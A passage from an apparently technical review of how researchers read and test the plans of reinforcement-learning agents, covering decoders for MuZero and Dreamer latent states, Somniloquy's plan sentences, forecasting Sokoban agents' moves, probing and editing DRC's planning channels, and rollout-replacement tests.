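The surface was also strongly warped. Some situations that differ only slightly in position and velocity lay far apart in the latent space because the car can't get directly from one to the other. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero groups situations by how easily the car can move between them. But they note that in MountainCar, situations the car can easily move between also have similar values, because there is one starting region and one goal. The plots therefore can't show whether MuZero organises its latent states by ease of movement or by value.

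More importantly for decoding, they also found that encoded and imagined latent states of the same drive can pass through completely different regions of the latent space. They computed the states of a successful run twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the model imagine the rest with the same actions. They saw this difference repeatedly across experiments. MuZero's training doesn't require an imagined state to resemble the encoded version of the same situation, as long as the predictions made from it are right.

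A decoder trained only on encoded states would thus receive imagined states unlike any in its training data, and it could produce nonsense even from a rollout that is useful to the agent. A "blindfold" test by de Vries and colleagues suggests that such rollouts are useful. The agent received real observations only at fixed intervals and relied on imagined states in between. All the versions of MuZero they tested, including the ordinary one, still solved MountainCar with one real observation every ten steps.

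The researchers tried two additions to the training. The first penalises the distance between an imagined state and the encoding of the real observation for the same moment. The second adds a decoder and penalises the difference between the real observation and the one decoded from the imagined state:

$$\sum_k \lVert \text{enc}(s_{t+k}) - \tilde s_{t}^{\,k} \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \lVert s_{t+k} - \text{dec}(\tilde s_{t}^{\,k}) \rVert^2,$$

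where $\tilde s_t^{\,k}$ is the state imagined $k$ steps after time $t$. The first penalty made the two sequences nearly coincide, and the second brought them closer. Both sped up learning in MountainCar, although every version ended at the same level. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, neither helped overall. One version trained with the first penalty solved MountainCar with up to 200 steps between observations, but this result comes from a single run.

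These tasks are much smaller than Go or Atari, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that projecting an Atari game's latent states into three dimensions would make little sense. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) therefore used a decoder to study five games. In the Atari games, the decoder reproduces only the current colour frame, and the researchers multiplied its loss by 25 because the images are complex. They also added a loss that aligns imagined states with encoded ones. For each game, they trained a second MuZero without a decoder to check whether these additions changed how well the agent plays. This check is needed because the extra losses alter the latent states, so the pictures come from a modified agent. If that agent plays as well as ordinary MuZero, the pictures are more relevant to ordinary MuZero, but the two agents' latent states could still differ.

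### How Thinker keeps its frames readable

Thinker's designers wanted a world model that concentrates on what matters for the task and still produces frames that people can watch. The first of its two networks, which predicts rewards and images, could have learned by comparing each predicted frame with the real one pixel by pixel. Chung and colleagues feared that it would then waste capacity on irrelevant details, so they used a feature loss:

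$$\mathcal{L}(\hat s, s) = \lVert g(\hat s) - g(s) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat s$ is the predicted frame, $s$ is the real frame, and $g$ is the part of the second network that converts an image into features. The second network learns to predict values and moves, so $g$ learns to respond to whatever helps with those predictions. If it responds strongly to boxes and weakly to floor texture, a misplaced box increases the loss much more than a wrong texture does.

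No part of this loss compares pixels, so the predicted frames could have looked like noise with the right features, but Chung and colleagues report that they were of high quality. They attribute this to $g$ being a convolutional network, which processes an image in small patches and so preserves where things are. The feature loss doesn't check details that $g$ doesn't respond to, so a viewer has less reason to trust them. Researchers can add another loss to make such a detail visible, even if it is a tile that has no effect on reward.

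Chung and colleagues also trained the agent in Sokoban with several other world models, including one equivalent to MuZero's, which is a single network that predicts no images. The agent needed both the two-network design and some form of image prediction to perform well. Replacing the feature loss with a pixel-by-pixel comparison made only a marginal difference. They suggest this is because every pixel matters about equally in Sokoban, which may not hold in a game like *Breakout*, where the ball is small.

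This seems to contradict the case for value-equivalent models, since here the model that had to draw the scene produced the stronger agent, but the two results may reflect different constraints. Grimm's argument concerns models with too little capacity to represent everything. Chung and colleagues trained for 50 million frames, a tenth or less of what most earlier work on Sokoban had used, and they argue that predicted images reduce the data needed to learn values. If the predicted board shows a nearly finished level, the second network can learn from the image that the value should be high. Without images, it would have to infer this from the starting position and a list of moves.

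### Somniloquy's sentences

A video of a household robot's plan may take as long to watch as the plan takes to carry out, and the viewer still has to notice what matters in it. Barker and Leonetti instead translate Dreamer's latent plans into sentences, using a method they call Somniloquy. They want the sentences to describe predicted effects as well as actions, because an owner told only that the robot will wipe the table doesn't know what will happen to the cups on it.

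The translator is a transformer of the kind used to translate between human languages. It takes a fixed-length sequence of latent states and converts each into a vector of a standard size. Its first half processes the whole sequence together. Its second half then writes the description one word at a time:

$$\epsilon = T_{\text{enc}}(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}), \qquad l_n \sim T_{\text{dec}}(l_n \mid \epsilon, l_{<n}),$$

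where $M$ is the number of latent states, $l_n$ is the next word and $l_{<n}$ stands for the words already written.

To learn this, the translator needs latent sequences paired with correct descriptions. For each environment, Barker and Leonetti wrote a program called the narrator, which describes what happened by applying fixed rules to the simulator's true states. The world model never receives those true states, and a finished agent can run without the narrator. Human or machine descriptions could replace the narrator's.

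The translator can only use words that the narrator can produce, so if the narrator's rules don't mention a cup falling over, the translation can't either, however clearly the latent state represents it. The translator also has the same weakness as DreamerV3's image decoder, because it learns from latent states that the encoder computed from real observations, but Barker and Leonetti apply it to imagined ones.

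The researchers first tested the translator in two environments without randomness. Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft* in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. AI2-THOR is a realistic 3D simulator of homes, where the agent earned a reward the first time it picked up each object in a kitchen. The translator described a 16-step plan, the same length as the rollouts that train Dreamer's policy. The researchers then carried out the plan, had the narrator describe the result and compared the two texts. They did this over 15 episodes at regular points in training and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

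Barker and Leonetti used BLEU-4, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on how many runs of one to four words they share. Scores in Crafter stayed high throughout training, even as the latent states and the policy changed. Scores in AI2-THOR were lower and varied more, but Barker and Leonetti still consider them good and suggest that AI2-THOR may be harder to translate.

A translation can get a high BLEU-4 score despite an important mistake. If the narrator writes "I will go to the table and take the knife" and the translation ends in "fork" instead, it still scores 0.88, because nine of the ten words match and so do most of the longer word sequences. Barker and Leonetti tried several other common translation measures and found only small variations. They also made Crafter easier by keeping the same generated world for every episode of a training run, so the scores there don't show how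 well the translator would describe plans in an unfamiliar world.

Barker and Leonetti present the sentences as the agent stating its plan before it acts. But in the terms used earlier, the sentences describe an observer's rollout, because DreamerV3 doesn't consult imagined futures when it chooses a move. The test carries out the planned actions as given, so it measures whether the effects described in the sentences occur, not whether the agent would choose those actions itself.

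### Thirty plans from one starting point

Comparing one plan with one outcome doesn't work when the environment is random, because even a perfect forecast will often differ from what happens. Barker and Leonetti built a small gridworld with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. From each starting state, they sampled 30 plans, translated them into sentences and counted how often the sentences named each destination. They compared these frequencies with the true probabilities using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

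For example, if a teleporter has two equally likely exits and 18 of the 30 translations name the first, the estimate is 60% to 40% and the distance is 0.1. Even a perfect model and translator would be off by about 0.07 on average here, because 30 translations are a small random sample. Barker and Leonetti call the match between the translated plans and the true probabilities "somewhat" accurate and leave the cause of the remaining difference to further work.

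### When the translation changes the agent

Engineers can train the translator in two ways. They can let its errors adjust only the translator, or they can let them adjust the world model as well, so that the latent states become easier to describe. In the second case, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}}.$$

Barker and Leonetti set $\beta$ to 10, which gave the translation loss roughly the same size as the loss for reconstructing observations.

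The translations were about equally good whether or not the translation loss shaped the agent's latent states. This suggests that the states already contained most of what the narrator describes, at least in Dreamer, which also trains them to reconstruct images. Shaping the states with the translation loss made no significant difference to the agent's play in Crafter. In AI2-THOR, agents trained this way appeared to earn higher and steadier rewards, and in the gridworld their results varied less. Barker and Leonetti therefore make the shared loss their default. Translation scores in AI2-THOR were slightly lower with it, perhaps because the more successful agents reached more kinds of situations and had more to model.

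Because the loss is shared, training the translator also changes the agent it describes. This doesn't matter if engineers deploy the altered agent, but it does if they want to inspect an existing one. Barker and Leonetti point to a parallel project in which Wu and colleagues freeze a trained Dreamer model and fine-tune a vision-language model to describe its latent states. This leaves the world model unchanged, but the translator needs orders of magnitude more parameters.

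### Two possible sources of error

When a translated plan doesn't match the outcome, the error may come from the world model or the translator, just as an error in a picture may come from the world model or the decoder. Barker and Leonetti name this as one of the main limitations of their work.

Agreement between a sentence and the agent's later behaviour is also ambiguous. The translator chooses each word partly from the words before it, so it can learn that "walk to the tree" is usually followed by "collect wood". If the agent then collects wood, the sentence scores highly even if the latent states contained nothing about this. Crafter's fixed world makes such predictions more likely to be right. Running the translator on latent states from unrelated plans would show how much of its score comes from these word patterns, because the score should fall sharply if the sentences depend on the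 plan.

A second experiment by Barker and Leonetti gives some indirect evidence that the sentences track the latent states. They trained a world model on random exploration of a gridworld, without rewards, and then trained policies inside it to reach goals stated in words, such as "go to the red key". The policy earned a reward of 1 at the first imagined state where the translation contained the goal phrase. If the translator had often reported the red key wrongly, the policy would have learned to go elsewhere. But after 100 training updates, the policies for all four goals succeeded in every test in the real environment. This supports the translations of four simple events in one fixed gridworld, and such events are far easier to describe than a 16-step plan in a kitchen.

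### Rollouts in a form the agent also uses

Some agents avoid the translation problem because they imagine in words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, use a language model as the world model for tasks such as ALFWorld, a household simulation played entirely in text. The model receives a description of the current situation and an action, and it writes a description of what follows. The agent chooses its real action $a_t$ from the current description $s_t$ and the imagined text $\hat\tau_t$ together:

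$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \hat\tau_t).$$

A person can read the same words the agent receives. If the imagined text places the mug in the fridge and the mug isn't there, the error comes from the world model, since there is no separate translator. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure the world model's accuracy directly by breaking predicted and real descriptions into single facts and comparing them. Accuracy fell as the agent looked further ahead, and the agent's success rate peaked when it looked three steps ahead.

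The text may not contain everything that went into the decision. The agent decides at each step how far to look ahead, and when it chooses zero there is no rollout to read. In the version that needs no extra training, the agent writes a reflection on the imagined future and then acts on that reflection, so a viewer would need to see both the rollout and the reflection. Reading all of this would also take time, since in ALFWorld the world model can generate up to 192 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of up to five imagined steps, or up to 960 tokens before a single action.

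A robot's rollouts concern physical scenes, so they usually need a decoder. In *DREAMSTEER*, a robot policy proposes several short sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the latent states that each would produce. The decoder has no role in training the world model, and one passage in the paper's supplement describes it as serving only for visualisation. The equations for choosing an action show that it does more than that. They pass the decoded frames to a second model, which scores how much progress each frame makes on the instruction compared with the frame before:

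$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+j-1}, \hat o_{t+j}, \ell).$$

Here $\hat o$ is a decoded frame (except the first, which is the real image), $\ell$ is the instruction and $H$ is the number of steps. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest total. A decoding error in DREAMSTEER can therefore change what the robot does, whereas in DreamerV3 it misleads only the viewer.

The researchers checked whether the decoded frames retain enough information for this ranking. They scored real video clips and imagined versions of the same clips, and the scores had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They consider this good enough because the robot only has to pick the better candidate. Their model, which predicts in latent space, was also faster, taking 0.59 seconds for a rollout that took a video-generating model 23.12 seconds on the same hardware.

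The ranking still fails in some cases because the scoring model receives only one camera view, and different outcomes can look alike from it. A gripper just in front of a cup and one already around it can produce nearly the same frame, and a person watching that view couldn't tell them apart either. The latent states may distinguish the two, since the world model can take in up to four camera views.

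## How well a displayed plan predicts what the agent does next

A plan displayed before the agent moves is also a forecast, so an observer can check it against what the agent does next. Chung and colleagues (2024) compared four Sokoban agents and measured how much an agent's internal computations help to predict its moves.

MuZero and Thinker are explicit planners, which run rollouts to choose their actions. DRC is an implicit planner, which behaves as if it plans but has no world model or planning algorithm. The fourth agent, IMPALA, is an ordinary policy network.

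### Forecasting five moves

Chung and colleagues trained each agent on 25 million steps of play. They then recorded it playing and trained a separate neural network to predict the agent's next five moves from the current board and the move it had just chosen. A prediction counts as correct only if all five moves are right. If errors on different moves were independent, a network that got 83% of single moves right would get only 40% of its predictions right, and it would need to get 97% of single moves right to get 87% of its predictions right.

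For a second task, the researchers painted a random empty square of the level blue. The colour has no effect on the game or the reward. The predictor has to estimate whether the agent will stand on that square within five steps. Chung and colleagues scored these forecasts by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted visits that happen, with recall $R$, the share of actual visits that the predictor foresaw:

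$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here. An agent seldom reaches any particular square within five moves, so a predictor that always output "no" would usually be right.

For each agent, one predictor received only the board and the current move, while another also received part of the agent's internal computation. That part was the most-visited rollout for MuZero, all the rollouts for Thinker, and network activations for DRC and IMPALA. The predictors were trained on 1,000 to 50,000 recorded steps and tested on another 10,000.

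### What access to the plan adds

With 50,000 steps of training data, access to the plan raised the accuracy of predicting MuZero's actions from 40% to 87%. The gain for Thinker was similar, although it learns its own way of planning. Access to the plan also much improved event prediction for both agents.

The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved action prediction only moderately. Chung and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The activations may contain a plan, or they may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. IMPALA shows no sign of planning, so the easier description probably accounts for at least part of the gain.

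For the blue square, the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help with prediction. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignore the square because it never affects their reward. The world models did represent it, because the researchers had added a loss that compares each predicted frame directly with the real one. This loss did not make the agents play worse. Chung and colleagues count this as an advantage of explicit planners, because engineers can train a world model to predict something people care about even if a badly designed reward leads the agent to ignore it.

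### Simulating agents that never imagine

Chung and colleagues then gave the predictors for DRC and IMPALA an observer's rollout, made by running each trained policy in a separate world model. These rollouts predicted behaviour better than the planners' own plans did. The world model was so close to the real game that the policies behaved almost identically in both.

MuZero's and Thinker's plans were probably weaker forecasts because both agents plan again after every move and may change their plans. In DRC's simulated rollout, by contrast, the policy that will choose the real move also chooses every imagined one.

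An observer could simulate MuZero in the same way by repeating its whole search at each imagined step. The last search would start five steps ahead and look up to five steps further, so the world model would have to predict ten steps instead of five. Chung and colleagues left this out to keep the comparison fair. Their result therefore shows only that a planner's current plan predicts its actions less accurately than a good simulation predicts another agent's, not that explicit planners are inherently harder to predict.

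The result shows that a rollout can predict an action without having caused it, since DRC never received the simulated rollout. A high prediction score therefore can't establish that a displayed rollout contributed to the agent's choice. An accurate forecast is enough for someone who only wants to stay out of a robot's way, but an engineer who hopes to change the robot's behaviour by changing the displayed plan needs to know whether the robot uses that plan.

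### Forecasts from a poor world model

An accurate world model is feasible for Sokoban but not for many real settings, so Chung and colleagues repeated the experiments under three conditions that make the model worse:

- **A small model.** They cut the number of channels in the model's recurrent part from 128 to 32. This is the model that showed a box going through a wall, and in the same published example its frames lost the blue square.
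- **Dropped moves.** They randomly replaced 25% of the agent's actions with no action at all. The world model is deterministic and can't represent this chance, and in its predicted frames the player gradually faded away.
- **An uncertain position.** They displayed the player up to one step away from its true location. The world model sees only the current frame, so it can't work out where the player really is. In the example, the player disappeared from the predicted frames altogether.

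The second condition makes forecasting hard even over five steps. The chance that all five moves take effect is $0.75^5$, or about 24%, so a forecast that assumes they do will differ from the real game about three times in four.

Action prediction generally suffered less when the predictor used a planner's own plan than when it used a simulation of DRC or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues explain that an agent can plan without predicting every detail of the future. MuZero's search, for instance, depends more on accurate rewards and values than on accurate frames. A simulated policy, however, receives the faulty frames as input. If those frames are unlike anything the policy saw in training, it may choose moves that it would never make in the real game.

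A planner's errors can also affect its plan and its behaviour in the same way, so a mistaken plan can still predict what the agent does next. If the world model wrongly predicts that a box can pass through a wall, the agent may plan to push the box through the wall and then try to do so.

Event prediction doesn't have this protection, because whether the agent reaches the blue square depends on the world as well as on its choices. A correct list of its intended moves still leads to the wrong prediction if a dropped move leaves the agent one square short. The plans did better in some conditions and the simulations in others. Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind for these tests, and all the agents played poorly in the third condition, so the differences between conditions are less certain than the main results.

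### Limits of the comparison

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game and four algorithms. They also had every agent always take its most probable move, which makes behaviour easier to predict. If an agent instead took its preferred move with probability 0.9 at each of five steps, it would take all five only 59% of the time, so even a perfect account of its preferences would often fail to predict the whole sequence.

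The 87% figure also describes forecasts made by a trained network, not by a person. The network had up to 50,000 examples of how one agent's plans relate to its behaviour, so it could learn which parts of a plan the agent tends to abandon. The figure is therefore not the share of displayed plans that MuZero carried out, and a person who took each plan at face value might predict less accurately.

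This MuZero used Thinker's world model, which also made it play better than the original design. The original MuZero would still produce a sequence of planned moves, but its predictor would have no imagined frames to use.

### An agent with no rollout to show

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory is a grid with the same layout as the Sokoban board. Most later research examines a version with three layers of 32 channels each, so every layer stores 32 numbers for each square. Each layer updates these numbers from the values at that square and its neighbours. All three layers run three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. The memory then carries over to the next move.

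DRC learns only from rewards and is never trained to predict the next board, yet it plays better when it has more time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) held the agent still for the first six steps of each level while its network kept running, and the agent solved 4.7% more levels. This suggests planning, though a complicated set of learned rules could also benefit from extra computation.

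To find out what the network was computing, Bush and colleagues first defined two properties of each square that a planning agent might represent: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either can also be "never". They could label every square correctly only after an episode had ended, by looking at what the agent had gone on to do.

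The classifiers that they trained to predict these labels from the network's memory are called linear probes. For each possible label $k$, a probe computes a weighted sum of the activations $g$ at the square,

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g,$$

and outputs the label with the highest score. In the corner example, a correct reading of the plan would give "right" for the square with the box on it. It would give "never" for the target, because the box is going to stay there.

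Bush and colleagues used probes with only 160 parameters that process one square at a time, because a more powerful classifier might compute a good plan from the board even if the agent had none. Comparison probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so most of the information about future pushes came from the agent's own computation.

### Watching a plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, they usually saw connected paths leading from boxes to targets. In one level, the decoded plan at first took a box down a short corridor to the nearest-looking target. That route would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided this.

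This is the closest thing in DRC to a rollout that an agent tries and rejects. But the network doesn't plan its moves in the order it will make them. The arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several paths can grow at once. A viewer may therefore see the end of a route before its middle.

The researchers also held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and found that the decoded plans predicted its later behaviour increasingly well. Early plans often lack an arrow or have one pointing the wrong way. Most of these mistakes concern how the agent will walk when it isn't pushing a box, and they almost always disappear later. Bush and colleagues suspect that many of them are intermediate stages of the computation.

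Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes gives itself this extra time by walking in a small loop without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. The decoded plan's F1 score was about 51% at the start of these loops, compared with 68% at matched moments elsewhere, and it improved faster during the loops. When the researchers held the agent still for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. The decoded plan suggests that the agent is waiting until it has a better route, though the loops would look like a mistake to someone watching only the moves.

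How complete a plan looks at the start also depends on the network's design. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) applied the same kind of probe to new Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per move. A four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but a two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two played almost equally well. A sparse plan at the start of a level is therefore weak evidence that the agent will play badly.

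Chung and colleagues found that DRC's activations add little to forecasts, possibly because their DRC's plans were only partly developed. It was trained for 25 million steps, a tenth as many as the one that Bush and colleagues studied, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of extra computation appears mostly during the first 70 million steps of training.

The blue square is more puzzling. If the activations show which squares the agent is going to step on, a predictor with access to the board could find the blue square and check whether the agent will step on it. The five-step limit may be an obstacle, because an arrow on a square shows that the agent will go there but not when. Chung and colleagues' predictor also compresses the activations before using them, which could lose the details of single squares.

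### Editing the plan

A probe can be accurate even if the network makes no use of the information that the probe detects. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the decoded plan would change the agent's behaviour. They took the weights $w_k$ that a probe uses to detect a label and added them to the activations at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

If the network uses the same pattern to store its plan, this edit should insert the label into the plan.

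The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent takes without intervention, and a long one. They inserted "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. They ran the test on 200 levels where the routes were for the agent itself and 200 where they were for a box.

Edits to the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the agent's path and 80.6% for the box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. In Bush and colleagues' published examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests that the edits worked by changing the plan and not just by disrupting the next move.

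Taufeeque and colleagues carried out a stricter test on difficult levels from the standard collection. Their edit makes the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raises a probe's output to a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h),$$

where $p$ is the probe's weights. If the output is already at least $\alpha$, nothing changes. They compared how well each probe predicts the future with how often an edit based on it changes the agent's action as intended.

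| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Average effect of an edit | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for box pushes passes both tests. It can predict over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happen, and edits based on it often change where a box goes. Many of the failed edits would have got a box stuck, and the network seems to resist such changes. To allow for this, the best-case figure is the share of cases in which at least one of the alternative directions works.

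The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's moves. A display built from these probes would often be right, but edits based on either probe rarely change what the agent does.

The low score for the agent's moves and the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues report come from different tests. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent was choosing how to walk to the boxes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network's representation of the agent's own path matters only while the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test on standard levels also included pushes. Bush and colleagues also edited many squares along the route, whereas the stricter test edited only the current square and left contradictory information elsewhere in the memory.

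The same gap between prediction and effect appears in language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes probes trained to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. For two of the models, F1 was close to 0.6. But the features the probes found seemed to have no causal effect on the chosen word, and the paper concludes that planning is unlikely in this case. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that probes on foraging agents could decode the agents' positions 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. This may reflect planning, but habits of movement could also make a route predictable that far ahead.

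Predictive probes also seem easier to find than the mechanisms behind them. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had investigated, but not their results. The teams recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They did best on the probing results, had more trouble with effective interventions, and missed that the network plans from both ends.

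### Reading the plan without a probe

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read DRC's plan without training a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and identified 59 that store planned paths. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number at a square means a box or the agent will move right from there.

To test this, the researchers repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

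Edits to the path channels also worked better than edits based on probes, raising the success rate from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's moves and from 82.5% to 86.3% for box pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had mixed the path channels with other channels that only correlate with the plan. Such a mixture can predict well, but an edit based on it also changes activations that aren't part of the plan.

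The researchers also worked out how the paths grow. Some of the network's weights copy a path's activation one square further in its direction, and others let the path turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. These weights capture where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible, which is part of what a world model would have to represent. By making them 1.4 times as strong, the researchers got an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

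### What a decoded plan shows

A decoded plan shows much of what a viewer would want from a rollout, including which boxes the agent will push, where it will push them and how these routes change as the network computes. Intervention experiments also provide good evidence that DRC's box plan helps cause the moves it predicts.

But the arrows form a map of future moves, not a sequence of future boards. Each of Bush and colleagues' labels describes only the next push from a square. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the arrow shows only the first crossing. Bush and colleagues also found no sign that the network stores its moves as a timed list. Taufeeque and colleagues found a coarser form of timing in the path channels. Some are active well before a move, and others become active only as it approaches, so the network can hold back the second crossing until the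 first is over.

A decoded plan also lacks the predicted rewards and values that an explicit planner attaches to its rollouts. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked in the network for a value for each plan but didn't find one. With low confidence, they concluded that DRC doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. Their 2025 paper, however, describes a kind of comparison in which, when two paths for a box conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers think these activations work somewhat like value estimates, but they don't measure a path's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, so a viewer can't interpret the choice as a difference between two predicted returns.

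Rejected alternatives are also harder to see in DRC than in an explicit planner. An explicit planner's rollout into the corner would end with a picture of the stuck box. In DRC, a bad path may appear for a few ticks and then vanish, or negative activations may stop it from forming. The final arrows would show the box going right, but not whether the network had evaluated a path into the corner.

Probes also detect only what researchers have chosen and labelled in advance, whereas a world model that predicts whole images may show a viewer something nobody thought to look for. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses probes for the car's own plan and for its predictions about surrounding vehicles. A display built from those two kinds of probe would not show a pedestrian.

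Bush and colleagues trained their probes on labels taken from what the agent later did, so the probes learn to predict the moves that follow. If an agent regularly planned one route and then took another, a probe trained this way would tend to show the route it took. A rollout from an explicit planner could instead show the abandoned plan, which would make the rollout a worse forecast but a better record of what the agent had considered.

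## Whether the displayed future caused the action

When Bush and colleagues edited DRC's decoded plan, the agent changed its route, so the plan influenced its actions rather than only predicting them. To show that a displayed rollout also influences actions, an experimenter has to change the imagined future, keep everything else the same and check whether the agent acts differently.

### The replacement test

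Suppose an agent in situation $s$ has produced a rollout $\tau$. Before the agent acts, an experimenter replaces $\tau$ with another plausible rollout $\tau'$, leaving the observation, the network's weights and its memory of earlier moves unchanged. The total variation distance between the action probabilities before and after the swap measures its effect:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid s, \tau) - \pi(a \mid s, \tau') \right|.$$

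Suppose the agent originally gives its three moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the swap changes them to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the distance is 0.02, so the swap hardly affected the choice. If it changes them to 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, the distance is 0.55 and the agent now favours a different move.

The new rollout has to begin with a different move from the old one. If both begin with a step up, $D$ could be close to zero even for an agent that always follows its rollouts. The probability also has to shift towards the new rollout's first move. If it shifts to some other move, the swap has affected the agent's choice but hasn't made it follow the new rollout.

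An average over many situations can hide a strong effect in a few of them. An average distance of 0.02 could come from an agent that barely uses its rollouts in any situation, or from one whose probabilities shift by 0.5 in one situation out of 25 and not at all in the others. That one situation may be the one a supervisor cares about.

Many robot policies output a sampled movement rather than a list of probabilities, so the experimenter has to estimate the swap's effect from repeated runs. In the three-move example, with 100 samples before the swap and 100 after it, chance would produce an apparent distance of about 0.065 even if the swap did nothing, so an effect of 0.02 would be too small to detect. Using the same random numbers in both sets of runs avoids much of this problem.

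Removing a rollout can give a different result from replacing it, even in the same agent. MuZero chooses its move from its visit counts. In the earlier example with 30 visits to one move and 20 to another, exchanging the counts would cut the first move's chance from 84% to 16%. But the trained MuZero also plays well in Atari with a single simulation, because the most probable move under its prior is often the one the search would select. In those cases, removing the search would change little, even though a search with a different result would have changed the agent's move.

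### Plausible and implausible replacements

An agent's network learns to handle the kinds of rollout that occur in its training. If an experimenter replaces a rollout with random pixels or a Sokoban board with three players, the action may change only because the network malfunctions on unfamiliar input, and the test would then overstate the rollout's influence. The test could also understate that influence, because an agent that ignores an obviously broken rollout might still have followed a realistic one. Weber and colleagues inferred that their agent had learned to ignore the later frames produced by a poor world model.

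What counts as familiar depends on the network's training, not on what looks natural to a person. Most current video models generate images by denoising, which means starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. To learn this, the network receives mixtures

$$y_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,\epsilon,$$

where $y$ is a real future, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\lambda$ is a share between 0 and 1. Pure noise is therefore ordinary input for such a network, while a blank image is not.

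*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* describes a robot policy that does well when its action network uses features that the video model computes from pure noise. On one group of tasks under changed conditions, this policy succeeded 87.5% of the time, while a version trained with zeros in place of the noise succeeded 65.3% of the time. Blanking out a future is therefore a poor way to find out what an agent would do without it, because the blank input may itself harm performance.

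A model that includes randomness can generate plausible replacement futures itself. The experimenter keeps the observation and instruction the same and changes only the random numbers. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a pair of tongs. In the recorded demonstration, the gripper closes at the hinge and leaves the tongs slightly open. In a future generated from the same starting image, it closes early around the arms and squeezes them shut. An action network that follows the imagined future should close the gripper in different places depending on which of these it receives.

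### Thinker with and without its world model

Thinker's main result looks like strong evidence that its rollouts matter. Chung and colleagues report that the agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels after 50 million frames of training. An agent trained with the same learning algorithm on the ordinary game, without a world model, solved 56.7%.

The gap of 37.8 percentage points makes it unlikely that the trained agent ignores its world model, although Chung and colleagues designed the system so that it could. But the two agents compared were trained separately, and Thinker adds more than rollouts. Its tree representation also contains the value estimate and the base policy's move probabilities for the current position, which give the agent hints about what to do without any lookahead. Thinker's network also runs 20 times for each real move, and DRC's results show that extra computation can help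 a Sokoban agent even without a world model.

Chung and colleagues ran ablations, in which they changed or removed part of the system and trained the agent again. These included the comparison of world models described earlier. The researchers also found that predicting future values and the base policy's future moves was crucial in complex environments. These experiments show what helps an agent learn to play well, but not whether a trained agent chose a particular move because of the rollout on the screen.

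In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2021) studied MuZero in control tasks, Atari games and Go on a small board. They found that planning helped most during training, when it gave the policy better targets to learn from and more useful experience. Shallow searches did about as well as more complex ones except in the tasks that required the most reasoning. Thinker's later result comes from a game where foresight is unusually important, but it doesn't separate planning's effect during training from its effect when the trained agent acts.

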